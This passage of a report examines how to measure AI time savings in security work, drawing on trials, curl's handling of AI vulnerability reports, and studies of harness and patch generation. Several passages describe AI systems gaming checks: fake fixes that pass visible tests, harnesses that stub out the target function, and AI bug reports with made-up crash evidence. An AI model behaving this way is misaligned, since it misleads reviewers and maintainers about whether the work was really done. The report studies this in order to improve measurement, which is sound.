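Casoria and colleagues apply their model to a security operations center, a team that watches an organization's systems for signs of attack. Their center receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 208 need a person, and this takes about 69 hours of work by hand. They set both η and β to 0.75, since studies of such work mostly report time reductions of 22% to 30%. Putting their six illustrative accuracy levels into the formula gives these average times:

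| Type of model | Accuracy | Time compared with manual work | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, high accuracy | 92% | 83% | 17% |
| Commercial, medium accuracy | 87% | 88% | 12% |
| Commercial, low accuracy | 58% | 117% | −17% |
| Self-hosted, high accuracy | 88% | 87% | 13% |
| Self-hosted, medium accuracy | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-hosted, low accuracy | 45% | 130% | −30% |

These savings must also cover equipment and set-up. The high-accuracy self-hosted model saves about $630 of the center's $4,800 daily labor cost, but renting the five processors it needs costs $960. After simulating a range of values for each input, Casoria and colleagues conclude that most configurations lose money. When errors are found late, only the accurate commercial models are likely to pay off, and only if set-up costs less than about 10% of the labor bill.

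This result is weaker evidence about current AI than about how savings and losses add up in assisted work. The accuracy levels come mainly from multiple-choice tests, many taken by now-obsolete models, and the alert times rest on the researchers' own experience. The losses arise mainly because the analyst still does three-quarters of the work on every correct answer, so the time saved can offset little of the time lost to mistakes. When the researchers set η to zero, so that correct answers need no human time, the best models could break even with set-up costs of 80% to 90% of the labor bill.

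### Errors that nobody catches

The formula assumes that people catch every wrong answer. When they miss some, the measured speedup rises because nobody redoes those tasks. In the 5× example, missing a fifth of the wrong answers would raise the measured speedup to 5.6×, while 2% of all results would be wrong and in use.

The measured time leaves out the work that missed errors cause later. If each missed error takes 10 hours to sort out, that adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 hours to the average one-hour task, and the speedup falls to 2.6×. At 41 hours per missed error, the AI saves no time. People also make mistakes that nobody catches, so a fair comparison counts only the additional uncaught mistakes that come with using AI.

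For rare and expensive errors, it is easier to calculate how many the savings could cover. Casoria and colleagues do this for their most accurate model, which saves the center around $3,800 a day after model fees and set-up when it works without human review. An average data breach in the United States costs $10.22 million, so one breach would cancel about seven years of savings. A center that expected full automation to cause one extra breach every five years would lose money on it despite the time saved.

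### What makes checking cheaper

Checks that a computer can run take the least time. With a reproducing input, a file or command that triggers the problem, a reviewer can confirm in minutes that a program crashes. The reviewer still has to find out whether the harness caused the crash, as it did in HarnessAgent's 43 false crashes, and whether an attacker could supply such an input.

Automated tests can reject bad work before anyone looks at it. Yang and colleagues added a test that rejects any harness containing its own fake version of the target function. In one trial, GPT-5 mini produced 49 genuine harnesses with the test and 46 without it, because a rejection makes the model try again. But the test checks only for functions with the target's name. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a model invented a helper function with a new name to prepare the target's input, which the test would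 miss. Tests of patches have a similar gap, since a fake fix can pass every visible test.

A second AI model can also check the work. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark of real security fixes on which a model's verdicts agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. If 70 of 100 patches are correct, and the checker misjudges 15% of both the good and the bad ones, it passes about 60 good patches and 4 or 5 bad ones. About 93% of the patches that reach the human reviewer are then correct, up from 70%, but the checker also rejects 10 or 11 good patches. Human reviewers would accept a larger share of the patches they see, which may tempt them to read less carefully.

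Mathematical proofs reduce human checking the most, because software can verify a proof without anyone reading its steps. Lbath and colleagues describe one company's AI-written proofs that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries cannot crash. A person still has to read the statement being proved, which in this case covers only crashes and only inputs of limited size. A library with a valid proof could still send a password to the wrong server. Lbath and colleagues also note that failures in formally verified systems have mostly occurred at interfaces that the proofs did not cover.

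### Checking by people outside the measurement

AI can produce findings much faster than people can check them. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) had six models look for weaknesses in four WordPress plugins. The models reported over 1,600 findings in 32 hours of running time. The researchers could not validate them all, so they checked only whether each report included the one vulnerability they already knew about. A full check would have taken 400 hours, assuming 15 minutes per finding.

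When the finder skips this work, it falls to whoever maintains the software. The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer tool and library with billions of installations. According to Lbath and colleagues, curl confirmed about 5% of vulnerability reports in 2025. Curl's lead developer describes a typical AI report from that period in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the evidence of a crash was made up. On February 1, 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

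Invalid reports have since largely disappeared, but the workload remains. By October 2026, AI reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy", so curl could not ignore them (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones. A developer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function in minutes, but has to work out what an attacker could do with a real bug. In one October week, about 10 new reports arrived each day, and Stenberg spent most of the week on them (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). If each report took four hours, 10 a day would be full-time work for five people.

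Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, provides an unusually exact count. OSS-Scanner is a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects, and curl had asked to join. On November 5, it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with reproducing inputs and suggested patches. The developers took several days to reach a first verdict on all of them:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
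| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's accuracy was 91% if the task was to find bugs and 11% if it was to find vulnerabilities. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so a few of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open.

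Stenberg does not give the total hours. If we assume four hours per report, the 45 reports took 180 hours, or 36 hours per confirmed vulnerability and 4.4 hours per real problem. A measurement of the scanner's speed would not include these hours.

Stenberg's slides also quote an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security products. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them all at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The 30 minutes is the vendor's assumption, and few teams would read every finding. Checking only the 1,000 that the scan rated as high-severity would cost about $36,000, still more than 100 times as much as the scan.

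Curl may be an extreme case because it is so prominent. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that poor AI contributions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern. Results also vary with the sender. Lbath and colleagues found that 97% of reports to the encryption library wolfSSL were confirmed.

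Senders can check AI findings before reporting them to maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm reviewed first and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. The two groups may differ in severity and age, so the review may not explain the whole difference.

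The time AI saves can depend heavily on whose time is counted. Suppose a researcher working by hand needs 40 hours to find one vulnerability, and the maintainers need two hours to confirm it. With AI, the researcher spends one hour and sends ten reports, one of which describes a vulnerability. The maintainers spend four hours on each report.

| Method | Researcher | Maintainers | Total | Speedup for researcher | Speedup overall |
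|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 hours | 2 hours | 42 hours | | |
| AI, all ten reports sent | 1 hour | 40 hours | 41 hours | 40× | 1.02× |
| AI, researcher checks first and sends one | 11 hours | 4 hours | 15 hours | 3.6× | 2.8× |

In the last row, the researcher spends an hour on each of the ten reports before sending the real one. The researcher's speedup is much smaller than before, but the work as a whole is now almost three times as fast. The other nine reports may still have value if they describe ordinary bugs, and the comparison should then include the time people would need to find those bugs too. Anyone publishing a speedup should always report separately the time spent by each group that has to handle the result.

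### Building and tuning the system

Set-up is a cost that many tasks share. To include it, divide the set-up time by the number of tasks and add the result to the time for each one. Take a harness that needs six hours by hand and one hour of preparation and checking with AI. Suppose that building and tuning the AI system took 200 hours:

| Harnesses made with the system | Time per harness, including set-up | Speedup |
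|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 hours | 0.3× |
| 40 | 6 hours | 1× |
| 100 | 3 hours | 2× |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 5× |

The system saves five hours per harness, so it has to produce 40 to make up for the time spent on set-up. If set-up were left out, the speedup would be 6× in every row. A study should therefore report both the speedup without set-up and the set-up hours, so that readers can calculate the speedup for their own number of tasks. A team that buys a finished product should count the purchase price and its own installation and training, but not the vendor's development hours, which the price already covers.

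Casoria and colleagues spread set-up costs over three years, as is usual for computer equipment. That may be too long for AI systems, because a new model can make carefully tuned instructions obsolete within months. If the team in the example expects to rebuild its system every year, it should divide the 200 hours among only one year's harnesses.

Tuning raises a second problem, because a system can do better on the tasks its builders used to tune it than on new ones. Yang and colleagues avoided this by testing HarnessAgent on functions they had not studied while designing it. A speedup measured on the tuning tasks would leave out the work of adjusting the system to a new project.

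### Failed runs and repeated attempts

Studies can exclude failures before the timing starts. Yang and colleagues began with 336 projects and removed 93 that would not build or had no suitable function. This is reasonable when comparing harness generators, but an analyst given a project that would not build would have had to repair the build first. Loose and colleagues tried several times to get OSS-Fuzz-Gen working on their Java libraries and gave up. Any team that tries out tools before choosing one also spends hours on those it abandons.

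Other failures happen during the runs. HarnessAgent produced working harnesses for 202 of the 243 functions in its main test within three attempts. Assume again that each harness takes six hours to write by hand, and that each success needs an hour of human preparation and checking. Writing all 243 by hand would take 1,458 hours. With HarnessAgent, the successes take 202 hours and writing the other 41 by hand takes 246, so the total is 448 hours and the speedup is 3.3×. Timing only the successes would give 6×.

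Even 3.3× may be too high, because AI tends to fail on functions that people also find difficult. If those 41 functions take 12 hours each by hand, the totals are 1,704 hours without AI and 694 with it, and the speedup is 2.5×. In a more extreme example, Google reported in 2024 that an early experimental AI pipeline had resolved 15% of the bugs it was given, with "significant time savings for engineers". If all the bugs took equally long to fix by hand, the speedup could not have exceeded 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2×, even if the AI patches had needed no review.

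Results also vary between runs. Neef and colleagues ran every test three times. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known vulnerability in 55%, 70% and 65% of cases, and the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 found it in 50%, 35% and 60%. Reporting only the best run would give MiniMax a score of 60% instead of its average of 48%.

Taking the best of several attempts is legitimate if the measurement includes all of them. A model that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, but those attempts take three times as long as one. A person or a program also has to pick out the good one. For harnesses, a computer can do much of this by compiling and running them. For written vulnerability reports, a person may have to read all three, which triples the human checking. If the AI's result is the best of three, it should be compared with the best of three analysts'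 attempts, counting the hours of all three.

Elapsed time should include interruptions. Neef and colleagues repeated runs that produced no report, and their subscriptions' usage limits spread 32 hours of running time over several weeks. For a team with the same subscriptions, the elapsed time is several weeks.

### Parallel copies and model fees

Running many copies of an AI tool at once shortens the wait for results but not the human checking. HarnessAgent's main test took 9 hours 17 minutes, and ten copies that divided the functions evenly would need about 56 minutes, for the same total machine time and fees. One reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each of the 202 working harnesses would still need 101 hours. Beyond a certain point, extra copies only lengthen the reviewer's queue. Copies that search the same code also find the same bugs, and Stenberg's slides list duplicate reports as one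 of curl's problems.

Model fees should cover every run, including failures. Yang and colleagues report that HarnessAgent cost $0.215 per successful function, but it is unclear which runs this includes. Dividing the $35.73 total by $0.215 gives 166 successes, whereas the published success rates correspond to 155 after one attempt, 176 after two and 202 after three. The $35.73 probably covers one attempt per function, because the reported averages for two of the three other systems in the comparison match their first-attempt successes. If so, retrying only the failures, with up to three attempts per function, would bring the total to about $59, or $0.29 for each of the 202 successes.

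Loose and colleagues report that their Java generator took an average of 10 minutes and $3.20 per harness. The cost ranged from $1.34 to $6.25, and the most expensive harness took 20 minutes because the agents revised it three times. The average cost is about 15 times HarnessAgent's reported cost, but the two systems used different models and targeted different programming languages, and only the Java agents kept improving a harness after it worked.

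Both amounts are small compared with wages. An analyst who earns $100 an hour makes $0.215 in about 8 seconds and $3.20 in just under two minutes, so the more expensive harness is the better buy if it saves two minutes of checking. The seven Java harnesses cost about $22 in fees and found three bugs, or $7 per bug. If an analyst spent 30 minutes investigating each of the 14 crashes, the labor cost another $700, or $233 per bug. Casoria and colleagues likewise find that model fees are a small part of total costs, and that price and accuracy were almost unrelated among the models they surveyed.

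### The same rules for people

Human analysts have set-up costs as well. Somebody has to train them, and they need time to learn each new project. If the 200 hours spent building an AI system count, so should 200 hours spent teaching an analyst to write harnesses. Spread over 100 harnesses, either one adds two hours to each:

| What the comparison includes | By hand | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
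| Neither | 6 hours | 1 hour | 6× |
| AI set-up only | 6 hours | 3 hours | 2× |
| Human training only | 8 hours | 1 hour | 8× |
| Both | 8 hours | 3 hours | 2.7× |
| Both, with trained reviewers for the AI's work | 8 hours | 5 hours | 1.6× |

The right row depends on the decision. A company that already has trained analysts and a working AI system should use the 6×, because it has already spent the training and set-up hours. A company starting from nothing should count both. It will probably be in the last row, because a person who has never written a harness can't reliably judge one.

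Failed attempts should also be counted on both sides. Suppose an analyst attempts ten harnesses, spends six hours on each and finishes eight. Each finished harness then takes 7.5 hours. An AI system attempts the same ten and finishes seven. People spend 15 minutes preparing each attempt and 45 minutes checking each finished harness, a total of 7 hours 45 minutes, or 1.1 hours per finished harness. The speedup is 6.8× if failures count on both sides, 5.4× if only the AI's count and 7.5× if only the analyst's do. The AI also finishes one fewer harness than the analyst, so if the team needs eight, someone still has to write the last one.

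## What have controlled studies of people working with and without AI found?

The surest way to apply the same rules to both sides is an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without AI. If people choose for themselves, those who choose AI may be better analysts, or may use it only for tasks that suit it. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the AI. Most of these experiments measure AI-assisted work, and most of their speedups lie between 0.8× and about 2×, far below the figures reported for systems like Orion.

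### Random assignment and the crossover design

The simplest experiment compares two groups, one with AI and one without. It needs many participants because analysts differ so much in skill. With few participants, the faster analysts may all end up in the same group by chance.

A crossover design reduces this problem by having each person work both with and without AI. The two tasks have to be different, because someone patching the same bug a second time would probably remember the fix. Half the participants do the first task without AI and the second with it, and the other half do the reverse.

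Suppose Ana is twice as fast as Ben, the second task is twice as long as the first, and AI halves everyone's time:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 minutes by hand | 20 minutes with AI |
| Ben | 20 minutes with AI | 80 minutes by hand |

On task 1, the speedup appears to be 20 ÷ 20 = 1×, because Ana's skill hides the effect of the AI. On task 2, it appears to be 80 ÷ 20 = 4×, because her skill adds to it. The geometric mean of 1 and 4 is 2, the true speedup. If Ana had used AI on both tasks and Ben on neither, the apparent speedup would have been 120 ÷ 30 = 4×.

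Task order can also affect the results, since people get tired or learn something from the AI that helps them later. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a crossover study in which Java programmers did one security task with GitHub Copilot and another without AI. Four groups of 11 covered every combination of condition and task order.

### The Trento patching study

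*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a crossover study of patching designed at the University of Trento. Participants repair six vulnerable Python programs from open-source projects, two of them for practice. Of the other four, group A patches the first and third by hand and the second and fourth with AI, while group B does the opposite. Each of these four needs a different kind of fix, so solving one doesn't show participants how to fix the next.

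Participants must find the vulnerability themselves. They can search the web in both conditions and run the visible tests as often as they like. When they submit a patch, hidden tests check whether it is a fake fix.

Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelance developers for their main study, which does not appear to have reported results by early December 2026. They have published a pilot with eight PhD students, who had 20 minutes per program. The AI was GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model that the students used through a chat website.

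| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 16 | 16 |
| Mean time | 15.59 minutes | 13.82 minutes |
| Median time | 18.00 minutes | 13.98 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 5 (31%) | 7 (44%) |
| Passed the visible functional tests | 9 (56%) | 8 (50%) |
| Passed all security tests, including hidden ones | 7 (44%) | 8 (50%) |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |

The speedup is 1.13× by the means and 1.29× by the medians, and neither is distinguishable from no effect. The means differ by 1.8 minutes. The standard deviations were 5.33 minutes by hand and 6.23 with AI, so the standard error of that difference is √(5.33²/16 + 6.23²/16), or about 2 minutes. The plausible range runs from the AI saving 6 minutes to the AI adding 2. This range is rough because it treats the 32 sessions as independent, although each student contributed four.

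The pass rates are just as uncertain. The total time spent per secure patch was 35.6 minutes by hand and 27.6 with AI, again a speedup of 1.29×. One more secure patch by hand would have reduced the speedup to 1.13×. Biolo and colleagues had expected more fake fixes with AI, but both fake fixes in the pilot were made by hand. If AI made no difference, that would still happen about a quarter of the time.

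A pilot of this size is useful mainly for finding faults in the procedure. One student used a different model, installed on their own computer. Others were unsure when to consult the AI, and many ran out of time. The main study will have clearer instructions and a 30-minute limit. With 120 sessions on each side and the same spread of times, the margin of error would fall from about 4 minutes to 1.5.

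The choice of model limits what even the main study can show. GPT-4o mini could not process whole files, so the students had to decide which parts of the code to paste. The main study adds GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are newer but also small, and participants will still use them through a chat window. The results will describe developers using a free chatbot, not developers using an agent that edits and tests the code itself.

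### What a time limit hides

The pilot's averages count a session that ran out of time as 20 minutes, however long the student would have needed. A limit like this can make a real speedup look much smaller. Suppose five analysts would take 12, 18, 25, 35 and 60 minutes without AI, and AI halves each of these times. The true averages are 30 minutes without AI and 15 with it, a 2× speedup. With a 20-minute limit, the averages become 18 and 13 minutes, a 1.4× speedup.

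A time limit can also hide a slowdown, and this may have happened in the pilot. Excluding sessions that reached the 20-minute limit, the average time was 13.6 minutes by hand and 9.0 minutes with AI, so students with AI tended to finish quickly or not at all. If the unfinished sessions, with or without AI, would have taken more than about 34 minutes on average, the students would have been slower overall with AI.

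Leaving out the unfinished sessions doesn't solve the problem, because they are the slowest ones. Statisticians call their times right-censored, meaning we know they exceed the limit but not by how much. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical research, uses this partial information. For example, it counts a patient who is still alive when a trial ends as having survived at least that long.

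Biolo and colleagues plan to use the Cox model, a common form of survival analysis, for the main study. At each moment, it compares how fast people in the two conditions are finishing, counting only those still at work. If 5 of every 100 people working by hand finish in the next minute, and 10 of every 100 working with AI do, the ratio of the two rates is 2. Anyone who runs out of time counts as still working up to the 30th minute and then drops out of the calculation. An extra term accounts for some participants being faster than others on every task.

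The resulting ratio compares finishing rates, and it equals the speedup only if those rates stay constant. Constant rates of 5% and 10% a minute, for example, mean average times of about 20 and 10 minutes, so the ratio and the speedup are both 2. If people become more likely to finish the longer they work, a ratio of 2 corresponds to a smaller speedup. The model also assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout the session, which would be wrong if AI mostly produces quick successes and long failures. Biolo and colleagues measure the time to a submission that compiles, so readers will need the test results alongside the times to tell a fast wrong patch from a fast correct one.

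### Trials in security operations

Microsoft ran the largest early trial, testing its own product, Copilot for Security. This AI assistant is built into the company's monitoring software. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) had 149 novices and 147 professionals investigate a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud, half of them with Copilot. They tested the novices in October 2023 and the professionals in December 2023 and January 2024.

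The headline result is that professionals were 22% faster and novices 26% faster. The detailed results put the professionals' time saving at 23.1%, and they varied greatly by task:

| Task | Professionals' time saving | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an incident summary | 46.2% | 1.9× |
| Answering questions about an incident | 20.5% | 1.3× |
| Analyzing scripts | 10.1% | 1.1× |
| Choosing a response | −26.3% | 0.8× |
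| All tasks | 23.1% | 1.3× |

Professionals using Copilot took longer to choose a response, perhaps because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and choosing a response was by far the shortest task. The time saved on scripts could also be due to chance.

These savings are adjusted for quality. People with Copilot scored higher, so Edelman and colleagues estimated how long the unaided group would have taken to reach the same score. Suppose unaided analysts who score 9 points take 60 minutes and those who score 10 take 66. If the AI group averages 10 points in 50 minutes, the adjusted speedup is 66 ÷ 50, or about 1.3×, instead of 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2×. This adjustment is sensible, but it assumes that an unaided analyst could earn the extra point by working longer, which may not be true of someone who cannot read a script.

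The biggest time saving, on incident summaries, calls for the most caution because participants could paste Copilot's summary straight into their answer. The model that graded the summaries counted key facts but did not check for invented ones, which someone would have to do at work. The professionals also worked without their usual tools, which makes the human baseline weak, and Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what Copilot could do.

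#### Live operations

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) studied the same product in real use from March to August 2024. It used records of 95,522 security incidents to compare 89 organizations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not. It measured the elapsed time from when an analyst first opens an incident to when someone marks it as resolved.

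Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters. If adopters' time falls from 100 minutes to 77 while non-adopters' time rises from 100 to 110, adopters take 0.77 ÷ 1.10 = 0.70 of the time they otherwise would have, a saving of 30%. A before-and-after comparison would give 23% because it doesn't account for incidents becoming harder for everyone.

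In the first month after adoption, incidents took 3% longer than expected. They took 13% less time in the second month and 30% less from the third month on, a speedup of 1.4×. Only the last result is statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.049). Its standard error implies that the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 51%. The apparent improvement may mean that teams needed practice, but the monthly estimates are too uncertain to establish a trend.

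Organizations chose whether to adopt Copilot, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Bono and colleagues point out that a team may buy Copilot because its budget has grown, and then also hire more analysts. Organizations that expect to benefit most are also the most likely to buy it. The analysis excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours, though extending the limit to two days gives a similar saving of 32%. A larger limitation is that the records don't show whether analysts reached the right conclusion, and closing incidents carelessly would also reduce the time.

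#### Ten months with GPT-4

CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, examined how 45 analysts at the security company eSentire used GPT-4, but it did not measure time saved. The analysts asked about 3,000 questions over ten months, and only 4% of their requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, the most common uses were understanding commands (31%) and writing or editing text (22%).

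An assistant speeds up work only when people use it, and the 3,090 questions average about seven per analyst per month. If each one saved ten minutes, the average analyst would have saved a little over an hour a month, less than 1% of working time. Some analysts used GPT-4 far more than others, so a few may have saved much more.

### Reverse engineering and hacking

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 novices and 24 experts in 2024 and 2025 for a crossover study of AI assistance, *Decompiling the Synergy*. These are the same 48 people whose results Doria and colleagues later compared with those of AI models. Each person analyzed two programs, one with AI help and one without. The AI could summarize functions, suggest names and look for vulnerabilities. GPT-4o was the default model, but participants could switch to others of the same period, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

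Basque and colleagues measured points of understanding per minute. AI help raised the novices' rate from about 0.04 to 0.07 (a 98% gain using the unrounded rates) and brought them level with the experts. If understanding grew steadily with time, this would be a speedup of about 2×. They also give 0.06 as the novices' rate without AI, which would make the gain far smaller, but that figure seems to be an average of sessions with and without AI.

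The experts' rate rose slightly with AI, but the increase could easily be due to chance. AI may still have made a difference to them, since the study had only 24 experts and didn't test for equivalence. Results for individual functions suggest that gains on some canceled out losses on others. Experts with AI finished at least 2.4 times as fast on four functions that implement well-known algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, but took several times as long on two functions with custom code.

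The AI slowed some people down with false leads. Three participants wrote about a nonexistent buffer overflow that the AI had reported, and they spent over three times as long as average on the functions involved. The people who asked the AI to find vulnerabilities most often tended to understand the program less well, but this may be because struggling analysts asked more often.

#### RAND's trial

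*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps less skilled people carry out attacks. The research institute RAND ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial used three multi-step tasks, each a complete attack.

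On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically skilled participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and skilled participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without, but neither speed difference was statistically significant.

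Comparing only those who finished may understate how much AI helped, as in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest. Refusals also hindered people using AI. Half of them had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. An analyst with permission to test a system might face fewer refusals, so the trial is an imperfect guide to defensive work.

### What METR's software trials add

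Most of METR's evidence comes from ordinary programming, but its two trials illustrate problems that any study of security work will face. In both, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and chance decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports the results of both trials as changes in task time:

| Trial | Change in time | Confidence interval | Speedup |
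|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

In early 2025, AI slowed these developers down. The later estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include the possibility of no speedup. METR considers the later results unreliable and believes the true speedup was probably higher.

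#### Who stayed out, and which tasks

The main problem is that people who depended on AI did not want to work without it. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A single task like that can change the result. Suppose a developer has ten 2-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that takes 2 hours with AI. Together, the tasks take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a speedup of 1.8×. If the developer submits only the ten small tasks to the study, the measured speedup is 1×.

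METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse. Other developers submitted tasks and then didn't finish them when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, so the slowest manual work may be missing from the data for the same reason as in a study with a time limit.

The effect of the selection is hard to estimate because nobody has data on the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, found that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour. TFD got a saving of about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25×, by assuming that half of the tasks were missing and resembled the best ones in the data. This is a deliberately generous allowance for missing tasks like those submitted, but it would miss kinds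 of gains that never entered the study, such as the reduction from 20 hours to 2.

#### Timing people who run several agents

By late 2025, some developers were starting an agent on one task and working on another while they waited. Suppose a developer runs two agents from 9:00 to 11:00, finishes both tasks, and records two hours for each. The log shows four hours of work, but the developer worked only two. If each task would take two hours by hand, the true speedup is 2× and the recorded speedup is 1×. Recording only the minutes spent on each task would fix this, but people who switch between tasks find that difficult.

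Security teams now face the same difficulty with agents that search for vulnerabilities in several programs at once. A study could measure a whole day's work instead of single tasks, or record screens and divide up the time afterwards. METR is considering other changes, such as shorter and better-paid experiments with fixed tasks. Fixed tasks, which Biolo and colleagues already use, would stop participants from holding back the work that AI helps with most.

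#### What people believe about their own speed

The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Dubach (2026) puts the gap at 39 percentage points. If "20% faster" means 20% less time, they thought their speedup was 1.25× when it was 0.84×, so they overestimated it by about half.

Microsoft's novices were further off, saying on average that Copilot had saved them 38 minutes when the unaided group had taken only 5 minutes longer. Many unaided novices gave up early, which explains part of the difference. The novices with Copilot may also have been imagining how long it would take to do equally good work alone, which is a reasonable way to understand the question. Either way, analysts' estimates of their own savings are poor evidence of a speedup, and in both studies those estimates were too high.

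### Why the trials find smaller gains than system papers

The best-supported explanation is that assisted work saves much less human time than automated work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested both with the same AI system, a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. 167 professional analysts each judged 25 such emails. One group worked alone. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the top. A third group got the emails in that same order without knowing why.

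The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and read every email took 11% less time than those working alone, a 1.1× speedup that could be due to chance. Bono then calculated that if the agent closed the emails it judged harmless, as it does in the actual product, and analysts read only the rest, they would catch 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from not reading the closed emails, and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

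A rough calculation from the published times shows where the large figure comes from. Take 100 emails, of which 12 are malicious. Analysts working alone spent about 1.9 minutes on a malicious email and 2.4 on a harmless one, so all 100 take them 234 minutes. Those who saw the agent's verdicts spent 2.8 and 1.8 minutes:

| Method | Human time for 100 emails | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 234 minutes | |
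| With AI, people read everything | 192 minutes | 1.2× |
| With AI, people read only flagged emails | 34 minutes | 7× |

The published table labels these times as seconds, but they are consistent with the total for the 25 emails only if they are minutes per email and the total is also in minutes.

The 6.5× gain assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, and the agent made none on the study's 93 real emails. Bono also tested deliberate errors. The gain falls to 3.1× if the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, 80% of the emails it flags are malicious, and 20% of the queue is malicious. Analysts and an agent of that accuracy together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts alone, although that difference could be due to chance. Having analysts read every email would only partly solve the problem. When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict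 missed the danger 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone.

#### Newer models

Models have improved greatly since most of these trials, and two groups of researchers have returned to the same tasks to see the effect. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) repeated RAND's challenges in April 2026 with the agent Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost nobody had completed in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot. The full set cost less than $20, and people had to step in only when a process froze.

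Results were similar on the reverse engineering tasks. Experts had gained little from GPT-4o, but in 2026 three newer models working alone matched the best people and were four to seven times as fast. The gap between the models and unaided people may be larger, because the human top ten probably included some who were using GPT-4o. Doria and colleagues ranked all 48 people on each program, and each person had AI help on one of the two.

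Both comparisons changed the model and how it was used, since the newer models worked as agents instead of assistants. Doria and colleagues' results partly separate the two effects. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro also worked as an agent but did poorly, so working alone was not enough without a capable model. How a model receives the code can also matter. Gemma 4 31B averaged 3.2 out of 7 points on one program when it had to fetch code through tools, and 6.8 when the researchers put the whole decompiled program in its prompt.

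#### Different tasks, and checking

There is also good evidence that task choice explains part of the gap between trial results and announced speedups. In Microsoft's trial, the effect on professionals' time ranged across tasks from a 46% saving to a 26% loss. Experts in the Basque study saved time on standard algorithms but lost time on custom code. A trial averages over such differences, whereas an announcement can lead with the stage that had the best result. The gap also depends on how the human time is obtained. Trials time people as they work, while some of the largest published speedups rely on estimates or on competition records that include days of waiting.

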